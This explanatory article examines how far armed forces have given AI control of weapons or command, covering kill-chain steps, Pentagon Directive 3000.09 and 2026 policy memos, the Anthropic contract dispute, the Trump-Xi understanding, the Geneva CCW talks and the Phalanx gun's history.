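# Have armed forces given AI control of weapons? The evidence, and how expert warnings compare with deployment

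## What it would mean to give AI control of a weapon or a command

Armed forces use artificial intelligence (AI) to sort surveillance video, suggest targets, plan operations and steer drones. In some weapons, software also picks the target and attacks it without waiting for a person's approval. Governments have argued for well over a decade about how to regulate such weapons, and much of the argument is about what "control" means. Software has very little control if it only finds a truck in a video, more if it chooses to hit the truck, and still more if it decides that the road should be attacked at all.

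Public evidence so far shows that armed forces have let software select targets in narrow settings, mainly the close defence of ships and bases. A few reports also describe battlefield strikes in which a drone's software may have chosen what to hit. Armed forces use software much more widely for advice. No public evidence shows that an armed force has handed general command of its operations to an AI system.

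The United States is among the better documented cases, though its record still has large gaps. *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* (2026), radio station KJZZ's account of a review by the US Congress's audit agency, reports more than 300 Pentagon AI projects. The auditors examined ten, including software that identifies targets and software that helps officers with tactical decisions. The projects are under development, some at an early stage, so the figure is better evidence of what the Pentagon intends to use than of what it uses now. *Defining Autonomy* (2026), by Kateryna Bondar and Matt Mande of the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank, describes automatic target recognition as already routine in Ukraine.

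In *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul*, Tan (2026) interprets Pentagon policy as currently authorising no offensive fully autonomous weapons. He knows of no report to the contrary, but notes that the Pentagon has never directly denied deploying one. According to DefenseScoop's *Lawmaker questions Pentagon's plan to revise autonomous weapons policy* (2026), the Pentagon has disclosed little about how it applies its rules to particular weapons. The lack of public evidence that it has deployed such weapons is therefore only modestly reassuring.

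### The steps of an attack

An attack passes through a series of steps that officers call the kill chain. Armed forces vary in how they divide it, but six steps are enough to show where software is used.

| Step | What has to happen | Software that can do it |
|---|---|---|
| Detect | Something on a sensor stands out from its surroundings | Image recognition, signal analysis |
| Identify | The object gets a label: truck, tank, ambulance | Image recognition, decision-support systems that combine several sources |
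| Choose | One particular object becomes the target | Decision-support systems recommend; autonomous weapon systems choose |
| Approve | Someone with authority lets the attack go ahead | None while a person must approve each attack |
| Strike | The weapon reaches the target and hits it | Terminal guidance, autonomous weapon systems |
| Assess | Someone checks the damage and considers a second attack | Image recognition, decision-support systems |

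A decision-support system is software that finds, ranks or recommends targets or plans and leaves the decision to a person. In *Stop Saying "AI"*, Wood, Robbins and colleagues (2026) trace such systems to the 1970s, when they relied on complex decision trees that specialists gradually expanded with knowledge of the field. Developers now train them on data instead. The newer systems can recognise tanks, soldiers or aircraft in live sensor feeds and extract usable signals from radio broadcasts, phone calls and social-media posts.

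The "choose" step involves choices at several levels. An officer who orders an attack on enemy supply trucks on a certain road before dawn has chosen a type of target, an area and a time. Target selection is the further choice of which truck to hit. When software makes that choice, the officer approves the attack before anyone knows which object the weapon will strike.

### Where the person stands

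Military writers describe a person's role as in, on or out of a loop of sensing, deciding and acting. With a human in the loop, the weapon attacks only after a person approves that particular attack or target. With a human on the loop, the system attacks by itself while a person watches and can stop it. With a human out of the loop, the system selects and attacks targets after launch and nobody can intervene.

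*Warfare* (2026), a reference entry on autonomous weapons, treats the difference between "on the loop" and "out of the loop" as one of degree. Its example is a sentry gun that fires at anything moving inside a set area. A commander can switch the gun off, but the entry still classes it as out of the loop, along with the US Navy's Phalanx system and Israel's Iron Dome, because a person monitors and reacts far more slowly than the machine does. Under the definitions above, all three are on the loop whenever someone is watching with a working off switch. The disagreement is over how much the off switch matters when an incoming missile leaves a few seconds to use it.

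Having a person in the loop also guarantees less than it seems to because of automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's recommendation even when other information shows it to be wrong. Many scholars therefore ask for meaningful human control, a contested standard under which a person understands the use of force, can judge it and can stop it. The US Department of Defense's *DoDD 3000.09 ("Autonomy in weapon systems")* (2023) instead requires its weapons to allow "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". According to Tan, US diplomats explained in 2016 that they had left the phrase vague on purpose because the right level of judgment depends on the setting. The United Nations expert group on autonomous weapons has moved the same way. *Meaningful Human Command* (Hepworth, Assaad and colleagues, 2026) reports that the group now uses the phrase "context-appropriate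 human judgement and control", which does not specify who decides what a context requires.

### What Directive 3000.09 counts as an autonomous weapon

The most commonly cited definition of an autonomous weapon system comes from Directive 3000.09, which the Pentagon issued in 2012 and revised in January 2023. It covers any weapon that, once activated, can "select and engage targets without further intervention by an operator". The full definition, reprinted in DefenseScoop's *Pentagon updates guidance for development, fielding and employment of autonomous weapon systems* (2023), expressly includes weapons that an operator supervises and can override. An autonomous weapon in the American sense can therefore have a human on the loop or out of it.

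The directive requires senior officials to review many autonomous weapons. It does not ban them or require a human in the loop, though people often think it does. CSIS's *DOD Is Updating Its Decade-Old Autonomous Weapons Policy, but Confusion Remains Widespread*, published before the 2023 revision, pointed out that the phrase "human in the loop" appeared nowhere in Pentagon policy. The revision dropped the word "human" before "operator", as Human Rights Watch (2023) noted, but this probably changes little because the new text defines an operator as a person.

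A separate, semi-autonomous class covers weapons meant to engage only individual targets, or "specific target groups", that an operator has selected. This class includes terminal guidance, which is software that steers a weapon over the last stretch to a target a person has already chosen. The Council on Foreign Relations, a US think tank, likewise counts a weapon as autonomous only if it selects targets independently. That excludes "fire-and-forget" bombs and loitering munitions, which are drones that circle and wait, as long as a person picked the target beforehand.

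Delegating command means letting software decide on operations or give orders to forces, rather than run a single weapon. Hepworth and colleagues quote Australian military doctrine, in which command has five elements: responsibility, authority, decision-making, leadership and accountability. Control is narrower and concerns how subordinate or attached units carry out orders. Software could take over much of the decision-making, but it is hard to see how it could take over the accountability, because a program cannot be court-martialled. Directive 3000.09 was not written for this case, and it excludes systems that are not weapon systems.

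### One truck, five attacks

Suppose a brigade has attack drones with cameras and wants to slow the supply of shells to an enemy gun battery. Trucks bring the shells along a road behind the front. The brigade could destroy one of these trucks in five ways.

In the first version, the software advises. It searches hours of surveillance video, labels one vehicle as a military cargo truck and puts it at the top of a list. An officer studies the picture, checks what else is on the road and orders the strike, and a pilot flies the drone into the truck. People decide whether the label is right, whether this truck is worth a drone, whether bystanders are too close and when to attack, and they can change their minds until the last moment.

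In another case, software steers the drone. The officer has approved the same truck and the pilot has placed a marker on it, but enemy jamming cuts the radio link during the final approach, and terminal guidance keeps the drone on course. A person still chose the truck and approved the attack, but nobody can now call it off if a bus pulls alongside. The marker could also slip to a similar vehicle. The drone would then hit a target nobody chose, even though nobody meant to let the software select one.

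In the third version, the drone attacks under supervision. The operator outlines a stretch of road, sets the target type to "military cargo truck" and the time limit to half an hour, and launches the drone. When the drone finds a truck that fits, it begins its attack, and the operator, watching the video, has a few seconds to decide whether to abort. The software chose this truck over the one behind it, within the limits the operator set. Under Directive 3000.09, the drone is now an autonomous weapon system with a human on the loop.

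The brigade could make the drone attack alone by changing only the radio. The operator gives the same area, target type and time limit, but the drone breaks contact after launch, so people make all their decisions before take-off. If a farmer has bought an old army truck and drives it down the road that morning, no one is in a position to notice. The supervised drone may use the same recognition software, but it also has a working link to an attentive person.

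In the last version, the brigade commander gives a planning system the goal of slowing the enemy's resupply and lets it act. The system compares the road with a bridge and a fuel depot, decides on a night attack on the road, assigns six drones and sends the orders. The commander chose the goal and let the system run, but the software decided whether to carry out the operation, where, and what to risk. This is command delegation, and it does not require an autonomous weapon. The order could go to a human pilot who looks at the truck and approves the strike. There would then be a human in the loop for the weapon, but not for the decision to fight for that road.

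The wreckage can look the same whether a drone steered itself to a truck that a person had chosen, attacked under human supervision or attacked without supervision. To tell these cases apart, an investigator would need the orders given before launch, the drone's settings and a record of the radio link. This is one reason claims about "the first autonomous strike" are so hard to settle.

### Why definitions change the count

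Read literally, the American wording arguably covers mines, radar-homing missiles and some camera drones, because each selects and engages a target without further intervention. An armed mine explodes when something sets off its pressure plate. A radar-homing missile can fly to an area, search for a transmitter and dive on the one it finds. A drone with a camera can use a neural network to search a road for trucks. Mines fall outside Directive 3000.09 only because they are on its list of exclusions, which also includes cyber weapons. The radar-homing missile is semi-autonomous if a person chose a particular radar before launch, and autonomous if it searches for any radar of a certain kind.

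Heather Roff, a researcher quoted by the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit concerned with AI risk, asked whether "select" in definitions of autonomous weapons means choosing a target or merely detecting one. If it means detecting, almost any homing weapon qualifies. Many weapons also have several modes. The Lieber Institute's *Why Binding Limitations on Autonomous Weapons Will Remain Elusive* gives the example of C-RAM, a system against incoming rockets, artillery shells and mortar rounds, which fits more than one Pentagon definition depending on how its crew has set it. Anyone counting autonomous weapons would have to decide whether to count machines or settings.

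Under other definitions, far fewer weapons count as autonomous. In 2011 the British Ministry of Defence reserved the term for systems able to understand "higher level intent and direction". *So Just What Is a Killer Robot* describes this ability as bordering on general AI with a degree of self-awareness. By the ministry's definition, there were no autonomous weapons and there might never be any.

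Even careful analysts are inconsistent about what counts as full autonomy. Bondar and Mande write that no one has fielded a drone with true end-to-end autonomy, one that receives a goal, plans its own route, navigates without GPS, finds and identifies the target, and chooses how to strike it. In the same paper, they call Russia's V2U drone fully autonomous and say Russia is already fielding fully autonomous systems in Ukraine. All these claims could be true if the ones about Russia use a lower standard, closer to the Pentagon's, which doesn't require route planning.

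The physicist Mark Gubrud (2015), though a critic of the directive, credited its functional definition with avoiding arguments about free will and moral autonomy. A weapon can be autonomous without being intelligent, and the mine is the clearest example.

### Whether the Pentagon should replace its definitions or update them

*National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (White House, 2026), which President Donald Trump signed on 5 June, gave the Secretary of War, as his administration calls the defence secretary, 90 days to issue an update of Directive 3000.09 and required a review every year after that. The deadline fell in early September, but no news report of a new text had appeared by the start of December. In June, Senator Ruben Gallego (2026) questioned whether 90 days was long enough to properly analyse the risks to American troops, including friendly fire.

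Tan wants to keep the existing categories but define them more precisely. His main example concerns the "specific target group" that a semi-autonomous weapon may attack, which the directive illustrates with a particular formation of enemy tanks or a particular flotilla of vessels. In his scenario, a brigade sends a swarm of drones at a tank formation seen from the air twenty minutes earlier, but the tanks scatter to find cover before the drones arrive. If the drones may then hunt for single tanks in the area, they are doing something very close to independent target selection under a semi-autonomous label. If they hit the wrong vehicles, it is unclear what the commander who approved the original formation as a target is answerable for. Gubrud had criticized the same category on different grounds a decade earlier, because semi-autonomous weapons, including those meant to kill people, escape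 the review that autonomous ones must pass.

Bondar and Mande argue for a new definition of an autonomous weapon system because they think the decision to kill is moving from the drone to the command software, which combines sensor feeds, assigns targets and determines when to strike. Their definition would cover any agent that can select and engage targets without further intervention, whether it is inside a munition or runs as command software. They reason that the current test already concerns what a system does, not what it is made of, so the software is left out only through habit. They say this omission leaves the layer where the decision is made outside the safeguards.

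That argument is persuasive for the planning system that decided on its own to attack the road. Its wider version, which would apply the directive to any agent whose actions can lead to a kill, is less persuasive. The program that only put a truck at the top of a list could lead to a kill, and so could much intelligence software, but neither attacks anything. A definition that broad would increase the number of systems counted as autonomous weapons even if no machine had changed.

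The two camps agree on more than their titles suggest. Tan also wants the directive to cover "agentic" software, AI that plans and carries out several steps by itself, and expects autonomy to lie more in the network connecting weapons than in the weapons themselves. His proposed changes would settle more of the cases that arise with drones today. Command software needs a rule too, but that rule could be written without calling the software a weapon.

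### Image recognition, language models and superintelligence

The term "AI" also covers different kinds of system. Image-recognition software learns from many example pictures to label what a camera sees, such as a truck, tank or person, and does nothing else. A large language model, such as Claude, Gemini or GPT, is a general-purpose AI system trained on text that can summarise reports, answer questions and draft plans. Hepworth and colleagues stress that the two are different. Wood and colleagues urge people to avoid the term "AI" in these debates as far as possible, because a criticism of one kind of system often doesn't apply to another. For example, an image recogniser may mistake a tractor for a tank, while a language model may produce a fluent plan based on a false report.

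Some products combine the two. MetaConstellation, a data platform from the US company Palantir, uses image recognition to track vehicles and buildings and, according to the company, lets users question the system in plain English. In the truck example, the four versions that concern a single drone need only image recognition and guidance. The planning system is the only one that needs something broader, which could be a language model.

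None of the five requires superintelligence, which usually means AI that far exceeds human ability in nearly every field. No one has publicly shown such a system. *Warfare* finds no existing machine with anything like moral agency, and treats today's autonomous weapons as tools that an operator switches on.

American officials have lately begun to use the word "superintelligence" differently. On 30 September 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth announced a new Autonomous Warfare Command and credited "cheap compute, superintelligence, and advanced commercial manufacturing" with spreading low-cost precision weapons, in a speech covered by The Straits Times' *Pentagon creates 'Autowarcom' to expand AI and drone capabilities*. That spread had already happened, with technology already on the market. FedScoop's *What's new in Homeland Security's updated AI policy* describes "Super Intelligence"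 as the Trump administration's own term for artificial intelligence, and quotes a spokesperson for the immigration agency ICE who used it while citing a departmental directive titled "Artificial Intelligence". An official statement that the US military uses superintelligence may therefore be true in the administration's sense even if it refers only to existing AI, such as a drone that recognises trucks.

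## What official rules, contracts and agreements allow

The Department of Defense's *DoD Directive 3000.09 Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023) regulates how the Pentagon must design and test autonomous weapons, and which officials must agree before troops receive them. It does not ban these weapons or require a person to approve each strike. No version newer than January 2023 has surfaced. The 2023 revision lengthened the directive from 15 pages to 24 and added ethical principles and a full-page flow chart, according to Breaking Defense's *DoD’s clarified AI policy flashes ‘green light’ for robotic weapons* (2023).

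### What Directive 3000.09 requires

The directive's best-known sentence requires designers to build autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons so that commanders and operators can exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". The glossary defines "operator", "failure" and "state transition matrix", but not this phrase. Tan reads it as a calculation of risk that depends on the weapon's purpose, the time available to act, where it operates and how it might fail. On that reading, a ship's gun firing at missiles over open sea needs less human judgment per shot than a drone over a town, which is sensible. But it also means that nobody can tell from the text alone whether a given weapon complies.

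The directive doesn't specify when the judgment has to happen either. Before development begins, officials check that the design allows for that judgment in the weapon's "envisioned planning and employment processes", and planning comes before launch. A commander who studies a road, chooses the hours and the type of vehicle, and then sends a drone to find one could therefore meet the standard without seeing the vehicle it finds.

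Another clause also suggests that an operator need not approve every attack. A weapon must complete its attacks within the period and area that the commander and operator intended. If it cannot, it must break off or obtain "additional operator input" before continuing. That instruction would be largely redundant if an operator already had to approve each attack.

The directive requires three senior officials to approve an autonomous weapon before formal development: the under secretary for policy, the under secretary for research and engineering, and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, the country's second-highest military officer. The weapon must be reviewed again before fielding, with the under secretary for acquisition replacing the under secretary for research and engineering.

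The early review mostly covers design and plans. Among other things, officials check that the way the weapon selects and attacks targets takes account of the risk to everything that isn't a target, and that lawyers have made a preliminary review. At the review before fielding, officials require evidence that testers have tried the weapon in realistic conditions, including against an enemy who tries to defeat it. Operators must have adequate training and controls they can readily understand, and engineers must have shown that they can reprogram the weapon quickly if it misbehaves. A refusal at either stage stops the weapon. The aim throughout is to reduce unintended attacks to "acceptable levels", which, according to the glossary, does not mean reaching the lowest possible risk by never attacking.

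Many weapons never come before these officials, because the directive exempts several classes from the senior review. The exemptions depend on how a unit means to use a weapon as much as on what the weapon can do. Applied to some examples, the 2023 text gives these results:

| Weapon and intended use | Senior review? |
|---|---|
| Drone that homes in on the one truck an officer picked | No, it is semi-autonomous |
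| Gun on a crewed warship that shoots down incoming missiles while an operator supervises | No, the exemption for local defence covers it |
| The same gun in a mode that no operator can override | Yes |
| Drone that searches a road for any military cargo truck while an operator supervises | Yes |
| Jammer that picks enemy equipment by itself and does no physical damage | No, if it follows the rules for non-lethal weapons |
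| Naval mine | No, the directive does not apply to mines |

The drone that searches for any cargo truck cannot avoid review as a "semi-autonomous" weapon, because a general class of target, or a particular model of tank or aircraft, is not a "specific target group". Tan inferred this from the directive's examples, but the glossary states it explicitly. His scattered tank formation remains a hard case, because the operator selected one particular group, which then ceased to exist as a group.

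The review also has gaps. "Fielding" means putting a weapon into operational use, so a prototype can take part in tests, exercises and experiments before the final approval. In a case of urgent military need, any of four senior officials can ask the deputy secretary of defense to waive the senior review. The rest of the directive would remain in force, so the weapon would still need a legal review, testing and a design that allows for human judgment. But several senior officials with different responsibilities would no longer have to examine the weapon and agree.

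### The January 2026 strategy memo

Three years after the revision, the Pentagon's emphasis had changed. On 9 January 2026, Hegseth signed an AI strategy for the Department of War (2026), as the administration calls the Pentagon, and told it to become an "AI-first" force. He ordered seven projects to set the pace for the rest of the department, with a first demonstration to users due within six months. One of them, Swarm Forge, brings combat units and technology companies together to find new ways of fighting with AI. Another, Agent Network, is meant to develop and test AI agents for "battle management and decision support, from campaign planning to kill chain execution". Defense One (2026) described agentic AI as models that can complete specific tasks autonomously.

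Hegseth put decision support and "kill chain execution" in one sentence without saying which work people would do and which agents would do. "Kill chain execution" could cover an agent that passes an approved target to the nearest gun battery, or the planning system in the truck example, which chose the road and sent out the orders. The memo is good evidence that the Pentagon wants to experiment with agents at every stage from the plan to the strike, but no evidence that any agent has the authority to order a strike. The rules for such agents are also unclear. Tan mentions the company Scale AI, which describes "agentic warfare" as a future in which software will "plan, test, and execute" actions in several steps, and he could not tell how the directive would classify it.

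Hegseth wrote that the "risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment". Alignment is the degree to which an AI system does what people want. He counted testing, certification and contracting rules among the possible "blockers" and created a Barrier Removal Board that meets monthly and can waive requirements not set by statute.

Because Directive 3000.09 is not a statute, on a broad reading of the memo the board could waive the directive's testing rules and perhaps even the senior review, although the directive itself leaves waiver of that review to the deputy secretary. The memo's public text does not settle the question. It does not mention the directive, or human judgment or approval in the use of force. A classified annex, issued separately, may address some of this.

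Hegseth also wanted the newest commercial models in service within 30 days of their public release. The directive would not hinder this for a program that summarises reports, but it might for a weapon, because a substantial change to the algorithms of an approved autonomous weapon can require a new review by the senior officials. Thirty days would be a short time for a review that includes realistic tests.

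Trump's June memorandum, NSPM-11, put more weight on the chain of command. The White House asked for an update of the directive to ensure the "deliberate adoption" of AI systems that respect that chain. Commanders at every level remain personally accountable, according to a summary in Small Wars Journal (2026). This does not require a person to approve a strike, because a drone would also respect the chain of command if a general had authorised it to find and attack targets on its own.

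The directive and both memoranda come from the executive branch, which can rewrite them without a vote in Congress. In June, Senator Mark Kelly, an Arizona Democrat on the Armed Services Committee, introduced two bills, the Warfighter AI Readiness and Preparedness Act and the Ultimate Human Responsibility in Defense Systems Act. According to Frudd (2026), in *Bessent*, the bills are meant to preserve human accountability and judgment in the armed forces and to protect soldiers' skills as AI spreads. Congress had passed neither by late November.

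### The wording in Britain, NATO, China and Russia

Other governments have kept similar flexibility. The British Ministry of Defence's 2022 policy, *Ambitious, Safe, Responsible*, calls for "context-appropriate human involvement" in weapons that identify, select and attack targets. It accepts either real-time supervision by a person or limits that people set on how the weapon operates. The second option could allow a drone to search for and attack targets inside a defined area with nobody watching. British ministers have repeatedly said that the country has no fully autonomous weapons and does not intend to develop any, but this rules out less than it seems to if setting the limits counts as human involvement.

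NATO's principles for military AI, which the allies adopted in 2021, are vaguer. The allies promise "appropriate levels of judgment and care" and clear human responsibility in every use of AI, from aircraft maintenance to targeting. The wording closely follows the Pentagon's 2020 ethical principles, which Directive 3000.09 reproduces.

China has called for a ban on only a very small class of weapons. Its 2018 position paper for the United Nations talks lists five features of these weapons: they are lethal, they act without human intervention throughout the task, nobody can stop them once they have started, they kill indiscriminately, and they learn, so their abilities may exceed what people expected. A weapon that people can switch off lacks the third feature. In 2022 China proposed separating "unacceptable" autonomous weapons, which have these features, from "acceptable" ones, which may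 be highly autonomous as long as people can suspend them at any time. Under this test, the third drone in the truck example, which attacks under supervision, would be acceptable, and the one that breaks contact after launch would be doubtful.

Russia opposes a treaty on lethal autonomous weapons. Its diplomats say that the existing law of war is sufficient and that each state should decide for itself how to keep control. Russia's 2019 working paper defines a lethal autonomous weapon as an unmanned device, "other than ordnance", that carries out combat or support missions without any operator involvement. A drone that destroys itself on its target is arguably ordnance, so the definition might exclude the weapons that are now most disputed.

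### The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic

Companies that sell AI to armed forces can also set limits. Anthropic, the maker of Claude, held a Pentagon contract but refused to allow its model to be used for mass surveillance of Americans or for fully autonomous weapons. Hegseth challenged such terms in the January memo, writing that the department must have models "free from usage policy constraints that may limit lawful military applications". He gave officials 180 days, until 8 July, to write "any lawful use" into every contract for AI services.

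He did not wait that long with Anthropic, and in late February gave the company until the 27th to accept use of Claude for all lawful purposes. Dario Amodei, its chief executive, refused in a public statement the day before the deadline. Amodei objected to fully autonomous weapons because he considered today's models too unreliable to run them, though he supported partly autonomous weapons and thought fully autonomous ones might prove important for national defence. Sean Parnell, the Pentagon's spokesman, answered that the department had no interest in mass surveillance of Americans, which he called illegal, or in autonomous weapons that operate without human involvement.

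If both men meant what they said, they disagreed less about a particular weapon than about who decides. The Pentagon had a reasonable argument, since an elected government, unlike a software supplier, answers for its wars. But "lawful" is a weak limit, because no treaty bans autonomous weapons and Directive 3000.09 permits them after a review. A contract for any lawful use would therefore let the Pentagon put Claude into an autonomous weapon as soon as its own officials approved. Parnell's assurance described what the department wanted in February 2026 but did not bind it later.

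Shortly before the deadline, Trump told federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's products. After it passed, Hegseth announced that he would designate the company a supply-chain risk, a label that can shut a firm out of defence work. The press reported that American forces were using Claude in the war with Iran at about the same time. Anthropic sued in March, in two courts because the Pentagon had relied on two statutes. On 26 March Judge Rita Lin in San Francisco blocked the government's measures with a preliminary injunction. On 8 April the federal appeals court in Washington declined to suspend the designation under the other statute, so Anthropic remained excluded. Neither court had finally decided whether the government had acted lawfully.

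According to the Council on Foreign Relations' *What Trump's National Security AI Memo Gets Right and Leaves Unresolved*, NSPM-11 requires agencies to end contracts with AI companies that repeatedly limit how the government uses their technology, a clause largely seen as a response to the dispute with Anthropic. Small Wars Journal describes the test as a "repeated pattern of conduct" that conflicts with the memorandum's policy. Agencies can waive the requirement for up to a year, but must report waivers to the president's science and national security advisers. A company that wants to keep a limit like Anthropic's now risks losing its other government contracts.

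In April The Information, a technology news site, reported that Google had accepted softer terms, agreeing to let the Pentagon use its Gemini models on classified work for any lawful government purpose. The contract reportedly states that neither side intends the system to be used for domestic mass surveillance, or for autonomous weapons without appropriate human oversight and control. It also gives Google no right to veto lawful operational decisions, and requires the company to help adjust its safety filters when the government asks. These terms come from the site's reporting, not a published contract. If they are accurate, Google obtained a statement about the two uses Anthropic had refused, but no way to enforce it. The word "appropriate" is as open to interpretation in the contract as it is in the directive.

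OpenAI published part of its own agreement, which it reached within hours of Anthropic's deadline. One clause bars OpenAI's systems from independently directing autonomous weapons where law, regulation or Pentagon policy requires human control. The protection therefore depends on the policy, which calls for an appropriate level of human judgment and which the Pentagon can rewrite.

### What Trump and Xi agreed in November

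American officials claim to have reached an understanding with China as well. Trump met the Chinese leader Xi Jinping in Shenzhen on 19 November 2026. The next day, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent told CNBC that the two presidents had agreed that "humans should always be involved in any military decisions that SI makes". By SI, or "super intelligence", he meant AI in general, and he added that it "should not be allowed to be autonomous for major military actions". Later in the interview, he said the agreement was that no "major military operation" should begin without a human being involved. Reuters reported the interview in *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, published in The Straits Times.

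Bessent's versions differ a good deal in scope. If people must be involved in any military decision, a drone may not choose between two trucks by itself, but it may if they must be involved only in major operations. "Involved" is also vague, because an officer who starts an operation and lets software run the rest has been involved in it.

The Chinese account is narrower. In *习近平会见美国总统特朗普*, 杨 and 王's (2026) report on the meeting for the state news agency Xinhua, Xi calls on the two countries to communicate and coordinate more, guard against the security risks of AI and ensure that AI always remains under human control. 杨 and 王 mention no military decisions and no agreement about AI. The specific result they report is an action plan for "constructive strategic stability", and their summary of Trump's remarks includes AI only as a field for cooperation, alongside farm products and energy. The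 Chinese military's news site and China's internet regulator both posted the report.

Xi's sentence is consistent with Bessent's account but does not confirm it. Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026) presents both accounts under a headline that attributes the military promise to both presidents, but only the American account supports that headline.

Trump's remarks suggest that he and Xi discussed AI only briefly. He told NBC that they both thought at least minimal limits on AI would be good. When asked what the minimum was, he said they had not discussed definitions, 張 (2026) reported for a Hong Kong news site in *APEC｜特朗普：有與習主席討論AI 雙方一致認為設部份限制是好事*. At a press conference on the 20th, he spoke of "joint guardrails". Frudd reports that the White House did not answer a request for more detail before publication.

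Neither government has published a text of the agreement. They have yet to settle which operations count as major and how much human participation is enough, and neither has explained how anyone would monitor compliance, according to TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*. Monitoring would be difficult even with a text, because a satellite can count missile launchers but can't show whether a person or a program ordered a launch. One possible channel for working on this is a dialogue in which each country can notify the other of AI threats. Bessent had earlier met the Chinese vice premier He Lifeng to set it up, according to Mint's *Trump, Xi Agreed on AI Curb in Military Action, Bessent Says*.

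For now, the understanding rests on a senior official's oral account of a private conversation. It is weaker than the 2024 commitment to human control over the use of nuclear weapons, which both governments recorded in their own statements. It would matter more if Beijing repeated the military part in its own words.

### The Geneva review conference

In the same week, diplomats in Geneva were trying to agree on rules for the weapons themselves at the Seventh Review Conference of the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), held from 16 to 21 November. The CCW is a treaty that restricts arms such as incendiary weapons and blinding lasers, and its members have discussed autonomous weapons for more than a decade. The Turkish news site Anews reported that the members gave a group of government experts a two-year mandate to develop an instrument on lethal autonomous weapons by 2028 and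 recommend what legal force it should have, including whether it should become a binding protocol.

The conference settled on the word "elaborate" as a compromise. It did not authorise negotiations on a treaty, which António Guterres, the United Nations secretary-general, had wanted states to conclude by the end of 2026. Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's disarmament chief, and Julien Thorneycroft, the Swiss ambassador who presided, both called the result a "significant achievement". Nakamitsu insisted that the way to a binding instrument remained open. The International Committee of the Red Cross called the result a missed opportunity.

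Support for a treaty is broad. In the month before the conference, 163 states backed a resolution in the General Assembly's disarmament committee that called for negotiations on an instrument. The Red Cross wants a treaty to prohibit autonomous weapons that have unpredictable effects or target people directly, and to restrict the rest. Its case against the unpredictable ones is strong on legal grounds alone, because the law of war requires commanders to weigh the harm an attack may do to civilians, and they cannot do that without knowing what the weapon will hit.

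The CCW decides by consensus, so a majority counts for less there than in the General Assembly, and a few determined states can limit a mandate to what they will accept. Russia and the United States, which both voted against the General Assembly's 2025 resolution on autonomous weapons, are the most likely to have done so. Russia's reason, given in its working papers, is that existing law suffices. American diplomats have made a related argument in earlier rounds, and have also argued that autonomy can make attacks more accurate and so spare civilians. They have preferred voluntary standards to a ban that might rule out such weapons.

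A drone that recognises a truck may well hit less of the street around it than an artillery shell would. That accuracy is a better argument for rules on testing and on where such weapons may operate than for having no treaty. The Red Cross proposal would not rule out a predictable weapon that attacks vehicles.

The question of definitions will reopen during the two years of drafting. If a protocol used China's five features to define its scope, it could be fully binding and still cover almost no existing weapon. Tan names disagreement over definitions as one of the main reasons the talks have so far fallen short of their goals. Procedural disputes also kept the conference from reviewing how members carry out the existing convention. Nakamitsu complained that this happened at a time of more wars and more civilian deaths.

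### From the documents to the units

These documents show what governments permit or promise, but practice can be stricter or looser. Tan gives an example of stricter practice: the Altius, an attack drone from the American company Anduril that can carry out a whole mission by itself. Anduril has marketed it with an "operator on the loop", which would make it an autonomous weapon under Directive 3000.09. But the company's chief executive said in 2023 that an operator makes the final decision to attack or abort. If so, its users choose to run it as a semi-autonomous weapon, and the same hardware could be run as an autonomous one at any time.

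In October 2026, congressional auditors found that Pentagon teams did not always follow the department's own guidelines for responsible AI, KJZZ reported.

Outsiders cannot easily tell even whether the Pentagon has used the senior review. In 2019, seven years after the Pentagon created it, the Congressional Research Service knew of no weapon that had gone through it. In January 2023 a defence official told campaigners that he could not comment on individual systems, according to Human Rights Watch. Perhaps nobody had proposed a weapon that needed the review, or officials may have placed every candidate under an exemption, obtained waivers or kept the approvals secret. The Department of Defense requires commanders to get specific approval before they modify or use an autonomous weapon outside the exemptions, but there is no public record of how often they have asked for it.

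## Older automatic defences and nuclear command

The exemption for local defence in Directive 3000.09 covers a kind of weapon that armed forces had used for decades before 2012. *Mapping the development of autonomy in weapon systems* (2017), a survey by SIPRI, a peace-research institute in Stockholm, traces automatic air defence to the Mark 56, which Bell Laboratories and the Massachusetts Institute of Technology developed during the Second World War. By 2017 at least 89 countries had automatic air-defence systems. Each uses a radar and a computer to find incoming missiles or aircraft, rank them by danger and, in some modes, fire at them.

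These weapons contain little that an engineer would now call AI, but like the supervised drone in the truck example, they select a target and attack it while a person watches. Official investigators have also examined some of their accidents in detail, which is rare for newer weapons.

### The Phalanx gun

Phalanx is a 20-millimetre gun with its own radar, built to destroy missiles that have got past a ship's other defences. The U.S. Navy fact file *MK 15* (2021) dates the gun's first installation to 1980, on the aircraft carrier USS Coral Sea. It can search for, evaluate, track and fire at targets by itself, then check whether it has destroyed them.

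A search radar sweeps the area around the ship and measures the position, course and speed of each object it detects. According to SIPRI, the computer then applies three tests: the object must be coming closer, its predicted path must hit the ship, and its speed must lie between a minimum and a maximum that the crew can adjust. If an object passes all three, the gun turns towards it and a narrower tracking radar takes over at about eight kilometres. In automatic mode the gun opens fire when the object is about two kilometres away, shooting up to 75 rounds a second. The radar follows both the target and the shells so that the computer can correct the aim. In manual mode the computer recommends firing and a sailor fires.

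A missile flying just below the speed of sound covers about 300 metres a second. It would reach the ship about 27 seconds after the tracking radar takes over and seven seconds after the gun opens fire. A sailor could stop the gun in that time but would have almost no time to investigate. The useful human decisions come earlier, when a commander chooses whether to switch on automatic mode and what speeds count as a threat.

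Leaving the Phalanx gun on standby can also be dangerous. On 17 May 1987 an Iraqi jet fired two missiles at the American frigate USS Stark, whose crew had left Phalanx on standby because they expected no attack. Both missiles hit, and 37 sailors died. On 25 February 1991, during the Gulf War, the battleship USS Missouri launched chaff, a cloud of radar-reflecting material, to confuse Iraqi missiles. A Phalanx in automatic mode on a nearby frigate, USS Jarrett, mistakenly locked on to the chaff and fired a burst. Four rounds hit the Missouri, but nobody was hurt. Navies kept using the gun, and in January 2024 the destroyer USS Gravely used one to shoot down a Houthi missile that had come within about a mile.

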